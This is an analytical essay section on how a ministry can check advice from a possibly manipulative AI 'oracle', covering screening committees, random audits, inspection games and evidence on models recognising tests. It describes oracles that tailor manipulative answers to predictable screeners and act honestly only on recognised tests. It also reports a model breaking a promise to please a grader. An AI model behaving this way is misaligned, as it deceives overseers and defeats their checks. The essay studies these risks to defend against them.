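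If delay costs the ministry $2 million a day, it should wait about 16 days. At $5 million a day it should wait one week, and above $10 million it shouldn't wait at all. If the detection rate doubled, waiting three and a half days would be worthwhile even at $10 million a day. In an emergency, the ministry therefore gains more by assigning more people to check the answer than by waiting the full two weeks.

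A race between governments increases the harm from each day of waiting, and one ministry can't control that. If neighboring governments act on their oracles' answers the same afternoon they receive them, deposits may move to the banks those governments guarantee before this ministry finishes checking. Each government would then have a reason to shorten its delay, even if all of them would prefer that everyone waited. An agreement on a common waiting period would remove that pressure, provided that each government could tell whether the others were keeping to it.

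### Acting in small reversible steps

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) preferred questions whose answers people can check and solutions that people can reverse. A delay gives people time to check an answer. If nobody can check it, a delay only allows time for its persuasive effect to fade, for relevant events to occur, and for people with no better evidence to object. Reversibility helps with flaws that waiting can't reveal, because people can discover them by acting on the answer and then undo what they did.

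Suppose the case for guaranteeing all the bank's deposits contains a flaw that appears only once a guarantee is in force, and that a full guarantee would then cost $1 billion. Waiting two weeks before acting wouldn't reduce this loss. The ministry could instead guarantee 5% of the deposits for two weeks and watch what happens. If losses are proportional to the size of the guarantee, the trial costs $50 million. If the flaw comes to light at a rate of 0.1 a day during the trial, the ministry has a 75% chance of discovering it and stopping. Otherwise it extends the guarantee to all the deposits and loses the other $950 million. The expected loss is about $284 million, or about $97 million with a thirty-day trial.

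The officials can keep checking the page during the trial, so a small step keeps most of the benefit of a pure delay. It also does less harm in an emergency, since the bank gets some help on the first day.

The ministry still has to stop if the trial goes badly, and the cooling-off evidence suggests that people seldom undo what they have begun. The partial guarantee should therefore expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Being able to reverse a decision is also not always better than waiting before making it. Michel and Stenzel (2021) modeled a seller who adapts to the rules and buyers who expect their present mood to last. They found that neither a mandatory cooling-off period nor a right to return goods was better than the other in general, and neither always left buyers better off.

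Some decisions can't be divided into small steps. The ministry cannot merge 5% of a bank, and guaranteeing 5% of the deposits might frighten the owners of the other 95% into withdrawing them. Reversing a step also may not undo its effects. If the ministry announces a guarantee and then cancels it, depositors will not return to what they believed before. If every available action is like this, the ministry has to rely on checks made before it acts, and it has good reason to ask the oracle a different question.

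## When the oracle can predict the procedure

A ministry that screens answers, rotates readers and delays decisions follows written rules, which a capable oracle may know or guess. For example, it might know that three screeners must approve each page and that no decision takes effect for two weeks. It might also know how this month's analyst tends to judge a page, or even the result of a random draw, such as which answers the ministry will audit. A procedure that works against an oracle that knows only the rules can fail against one that can also predict the readers' judgments or the result of the draw.

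### Rules, people and random draws

Security engineers assume that an opponent knows the rules. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system." A design that many people use will probably leak eventually, and replacing it is expensive, whereas changing a key is quick. The committee's voting rule is like the design, and a random draw is like the key.

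An oracle can infer the rules for checking its advice even if nobody leaks them. Predicting how depositors will react to a guarantee requires broad knowledge of how people and institutions behave. That knowledge also covers how a ministry would check advice from a source it distrusts.

Hiding the safeguards may still be worthwhile. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) argue that this is more feasible than keeping secrets in ordinary computer security, because researchers control everything a contained AI learns from. They also recommend preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. But they concede that an AI must learn about people's preferences to serve them, and that the same information helps it manipulate them. Experts also disagree about how much hiding would achieve. Yudkowsky has speculated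 that a superintelligent mind could infer much about how the world works from very little data, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that acquiring knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation.

Developers of language models have largely given up that control by training on much of the web. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes restoring some of it by filtering details of particular tests and oversight mechanisms out of the training data. Cam thinks this is technically feasible but says the case for it still rests heavily on intuition. Such a filter could hide the instructions that a ministry gives its screeners, but probably not the fact that ministries use screeners. *consider keeping your threat models private* recommends secrecy but acknowledges that researchers outside the leading organizations lose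 access to the latest work on the risks and can do less to help.

It is easier to hide from the oracle who will review its answer than to hide the rules of the review. Suppose the ministry draws each committee of three at random from a pool of 30 after the oracle has answered, and 12 of the 30 would approve a particular manipulation. The chance that all three members would approve it is 5.4%. If the oracle knew in advance which three would serve, it could tailor its answer to them.

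The defense then depends on how the draw is made. An official who picks names "at random" has habits the oracle could learn, and anyone who knows the starting value of a computer's random-number generator can reproduce its whole sequence. If the ministry locks in the oracle's answer before rolling dice, the oracle can know the odds but not the result.

### A fixed filter narrows the choice

If an oracle chooses answers for their effects and can predict which ones the screeners will pass, it will give the most effective answer that passes. The protection from screening is the difference in effect between that answer and the most effective answer overall, which the oracle would give without screening. The share of manipulations that the screeners catch on average is a poor guide to this difference.

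In the three-screener example, a manipulative answer passed the committee 2.7% of the time if the members' misses were unrelated. Suppose that ten different pages would each lead the deputy minister to force a merger. An oracle that can't predict the committee's verdicts picks one page and succeeds 2.7% of the time. If it can predict them, it succeeds whenever at least one of the ten pages would pass, which is 24% of the time if the verdicts on different pages are unrelated. With 100 such pages, it succeeds 94% of the time.

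A filter is harder to exploit if it gives the oracle few answers to choose from. If the ministry permits only 32 answers and has correctly judged that none of them could do serious harm, the oracle gains nothing by predicting the filter. This approach requires a small set of answers, because the ministry couldn't examine every possible page of prose.

Asking again after a rejection makes the selection stronger, even if the oracle can't predict anything. If the ministry requests a new page after every rejection, a dishonest oracle whose pages are all manipulative has about an even chance of getting one through within 25 attempts. The ministry could instead investigate after three rejections in a row. An honest oracle, whose pages pass 72.9% of the time, would then trigger an investigation on about 2% of questions, while the dishonest one would get a page through on about 8%. These figures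 assume that the verdict on each page is independent of the others.

Training the oracle on the screeners' verdicts repeats this selection over thousands of answers and builds the result into the oracle. The training rewards whatever the screeners approve, including any manipulation they miss. It is meant to teach the oracle to be honest, but the oracle might instead learn to predict what the screeners will approve. Both would lead to similar answers as long as the screeners reward only honesty.

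钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The experiment separated what a company's leaders value from what its automated grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file, but could not finish its programming task without editing it. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

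The experiment tested one model on one kind of task, and the researchers deliberately created the conflict between leaders and grader. But the model did follow its beliefs about the grader over its beliefs about its developers. A ministry that trains an oracle on its analysts' verdicts should fear the same outcome. It would be safer to keep at least some screeners' verdicts out of training, so that their judgment remains a test the oracle hasn't trained on.

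### What randomness adds

Game theorists have long studied opponents who know the rules of a procedure but not its random outcome. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) traces the inspection game to Dresher (1962) and Kuhn (1963), whose work was prompted by the problem of monitoring arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the simplest version the paper describes, a party that breaks the rules gains 2 if it isn't inspected and loses 1 if it is, while complying yields 0 either way. The inspector gains 1 by catching a violation, loses 2 by missing one and loses 1 by inspecting a party that complied.

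Neither side can settle on a fixed plan. If the inspector always visited, the other party would comply and the visits would be wasted, but if the inspector never visited, the other party would always cheat. In equilibrium both act at random, with the inspector visiting two thirds of the time and the other party cheating a quarter of the time.

A ministry won't want an oracle that lies a quarter of the time, and it may do better by publicly committing to a random schedule of checks. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analyzes a game in which an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods, and in which even a detected violation leaves the inspector worse off than lawful behavior would. An inspector who commits to a random schedule gets lawful behavior for as long as any visits remain. Publishing the odds therefore strengthens the check, as long as nobody can predict the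 draw.

An inspected party can cheat without risk once it knows that no visits remain. Suppose the inspector has one visit for two periods, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first period a third of the time, but a party that sees this visit knows that nobody will come in the second. A ministry that plans 50 audits a year has the same problem after the 50th audit if the oracle can count them. It can avoid this by deciding at random whether to audit each answer, independently of the others, and never setting a total. Resetting the oracle after each answer also helps, because it then has no memory of earlier audits.

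### How often to check

In the two-oracle game, a random check always exposed a lie. Suppose instead that the ministry checks a random share *a* of one oracle's answers in depth before acting on them, and that each check exposes a lie with probability *d*. An undetected lie is worth *g* to the oracle, detection costs it *L*, and honesty is worth zero. The oracle escapes detection with probability 1 − *ad*, so a lie has an expected value of

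(1 − ad)g − adL.

This is negative, and the oracle does better by being honest, when

a > g / (d(g + L)).

With *g* = 1, *L* = 19 and *d* = 0.5, checking a little over 10% of answers is enough to deter the lie. If the gain rises to 19, the share would have to exceed 100%, so no rate of checking is enough. The table gives the share that the ministry must exceed when the oracle loses 19 if caught.

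| Gain from an undetected lie | Each check exposes half of lies | Each check exposes 90% of lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 42% | 23% |
| 10 | 69% | 38% |
| 19 | No rate is enough | 56% |

Better checks can therefore deter lies that more frequent checks can't. If each check exposes 90% of lies, some rate of checking will deter any lie whose gain is below 171. But an oracle that can predict how the auditors work will choose the lies they are least likely to expose, so the ministry should use the value of *d* for those lies. For a forecast that nobody can verify until April, *d* may be close to zero.

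The stakes matter so much here because the oracle's loss from being caught stays the same while its gain from lying grows. Von Stengel assumes instead that the penalty rises in proportion to the gain, so the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how valuable a violation would be. A tax authority can arrange this by charging a multiple of the unpaid tax, but a ministry has no obvious way to make an oracle lose more for lying about a large bank than about a small one.

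It is also unclear what an oracle can lose. If it wants influence over future decisions, it loses something by being replaced, though less if it expects to be replaced next month anyway or expects its successor to want the same things. If it cares only about its reward for the current answer, the ministry can take away only that reward. Designs that keep an oracle from planning beyond one answer therefore also remove most of what could deter it.

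An oracle that flatters because people rewarded flattery in training may not weigh losses in this way. Penalizing it through further training can still reduce the kind of flattery that is detected, but this is again training on verdicts, and it doesn't reduce the kind that goes undetected.

### A thousand checked answers

The ministry can also use random checks to estimate how reliable an oracle is. Suppose it verifies a thousand randomly chosen answers. If a share *p* of the oracle's answers are wrong, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. If the checks find no errors, the ministry can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.3%. If a check catches a wrong answer only half the time, this limit doubles to 0.6%.

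That result is strong if the oracle's errors are honest mistakes, but it is much less informative about an oracle that lies only when it matters. Suppose the oracle answers 10,000 questions and lies on one, about a bank whose failure would bring down several others. A random sample of 1,000 answers has only a one-in-ten chance of including that lie. If a mistake about the bank would cost $1 billion, an official who assumed a 0.3% chance of a false answer would calculate an expected loss of $3 million. But because the oracle chose this question for its lie, the actual loss is $1 billion, even though its error rate across all 10,000 answers is 0.01%, well within the limit.

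The ministry can respond by always checking the answers with the highest stakes and leaving the rest to the draw. This works only for answers that can be checked. An examiner can verify the capital of even the most important bank, but the advice that matters most is often a judgment about what would happen after a decision nobody has taken before.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

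The ministry draws real answers for audit only after the oracle has replied, so the oracle cannot tell while answering which ones will be audited. But the ministry might also use planted questions to test a new oracle before relying on it, and an oracle that recognized them could answer those honestly and be manipulative on the rest.

Current models recognize tests fairly well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The score was the chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest.

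Asking a model directly shows what it can recognize when prompted, but it may recognize less when nobody asks. A model could also hide its ability by answering wrongly, a possibility that Li and colleagues say nobody has tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used simple classifiers to read models' internal activity instead of relying on their answers. The classifiers could tell test prompts from real ones in all six models.

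The ability also seems to be spreading. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized the web-search test it was taking. Filtering training examples may not prevent test awareness. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researchers removed every example that showed awareness of testing from a small training run meant to reduce scheming, and awareness still rose.

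Recognizing a test can change what a model does, but it need not. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarizes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning, so these models looked safer partly because they had recognized the test.

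A model's beliefs about a test's purpose may matter more than its belief that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models on their best behavior would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured raised its success rate substantially if the description was correct and lowered it if wrong.

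The LessWrong user peralice (2026) tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on a task that tempts models to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, but the two may be compatible because the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The experiment is tentative, since it covers one task and peralice did the work in a couple of days.

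Developers can partly measure this problem in their own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of testing influenced a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic barely estimates whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Developers can also count how often a model mentions being tested, both in tests and in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the rate in most of its safety tests was similar to the rate in real use, but cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

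Planted questions are still useful if the oracle sometimes fails to recognize them. Suppose an oracle recognizes 90% of them, mistakes 20% of real questions for tests, and lies whenever it thinks a question is real. It would score 0.85 on the measure in *EvalDetectBench*, within the range for current models. If the ministry plants 20 questions with known answers, and the oracle's chance of recognizing each one is independent of the others, the ministry will catch at least one lie 88% of the time. If the oracle recognizes 99% of planted questions, the chance falls to 18%. An oracle that lies only on a few important questions would be even harder to catch, because questions with known answers are rarely important.

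### Combining the procedures

A ministry will probably use several procedures at once. Suppose a screening committee misses 10% of manipulations, a comparison of several oracles misses 20%, and checking during a two-week delay misses 25%. If the misses are unrelated, all three procedures miss 0.5% of manipulations (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25). If the misses overlap as much as possible, all three miss 10%, and the comparison and the delay catch nothing that the committee doesn't already catch.

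An oracle that can predict all three checks has a reason to make them fail together. Even a small chance that it can do so may account for most of the combined failure rate. If there is a 5% chance that the oracle can reliably find manipulations that pass all three, and the misses are otherwise unrelated, the combined failure rate is 5.5%, eleven times the original 0.5%. Adding a fourth predictable check that misses only 10% of manipulations would lower the rate only to 5.0%, because an oracle that can predict three checks can probably predict the fourth.

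Random audits don't have this weakness. Suppose the ministry instead audits a random 20% of answers before acting on them, and the audit exposes half of the manipulations it examines. It catches only one manipulation in ten, but it does so even when the oracle has predicted the rest of the procedure, so the failure rate falls to 4.9%. This mediocre audit therefore prevents slightly more failures than an excellent check that the oracle can predict, provided the oracle can't also choose manipulations that the auditors would miss.

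Differences between the procedures matter too. Babcock and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of safeguards, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all, and adding systems that detect attempts to get past the inner layers. For example, comparing the oracle's short-term forecasts with actual withdrawals could expose a page that had misled every reader. If the committee's rejections lead to an investigation, an oracle that fails at one layer may not get to try the next.

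### Oracles of limited capability

All of this assumes the oracle can foresee a great deal, and the common reply is that many useful oracles can't. Babcock and colleagues divide containment into light, medium and heavy measures. They doubt that light measures would contain a superintelligence but expect them to reduce the risk from weaker systems. They also argue that researchers in a competitive field won't adopt measures that make them fall behind. By the same reasoning, a modest procedure that the ministry follows every week may protect it better than a severe one that it abandons in the first crisis.

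The evidence on current models gives the reply some support. These models misjudge many transcripts even when researchers ask them directly whether they are looking at a test, and recognizing a test is probably much easier than predicting how three particular analysts will judge a page. For an oracle at this level, much of the arithmetic that assumes unpredictable checks may be roughly right, except for the mistakes that the checks share anyway.

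The weak point is that it may be hard to tell when an oracle has become capable enough to defeat the procedure. If capability rises gradually, the oracle's first attempts at manipulation will probably be clumsy, and the screeners will catch some of them and have time to adapt. If capability jumps between versions, there may be no such warning. In *EvalDetectBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87. A ministry that upgrades its oracle should therefore treat the new version as untested, and keep the old one in service until the ministry has repeated its checks.
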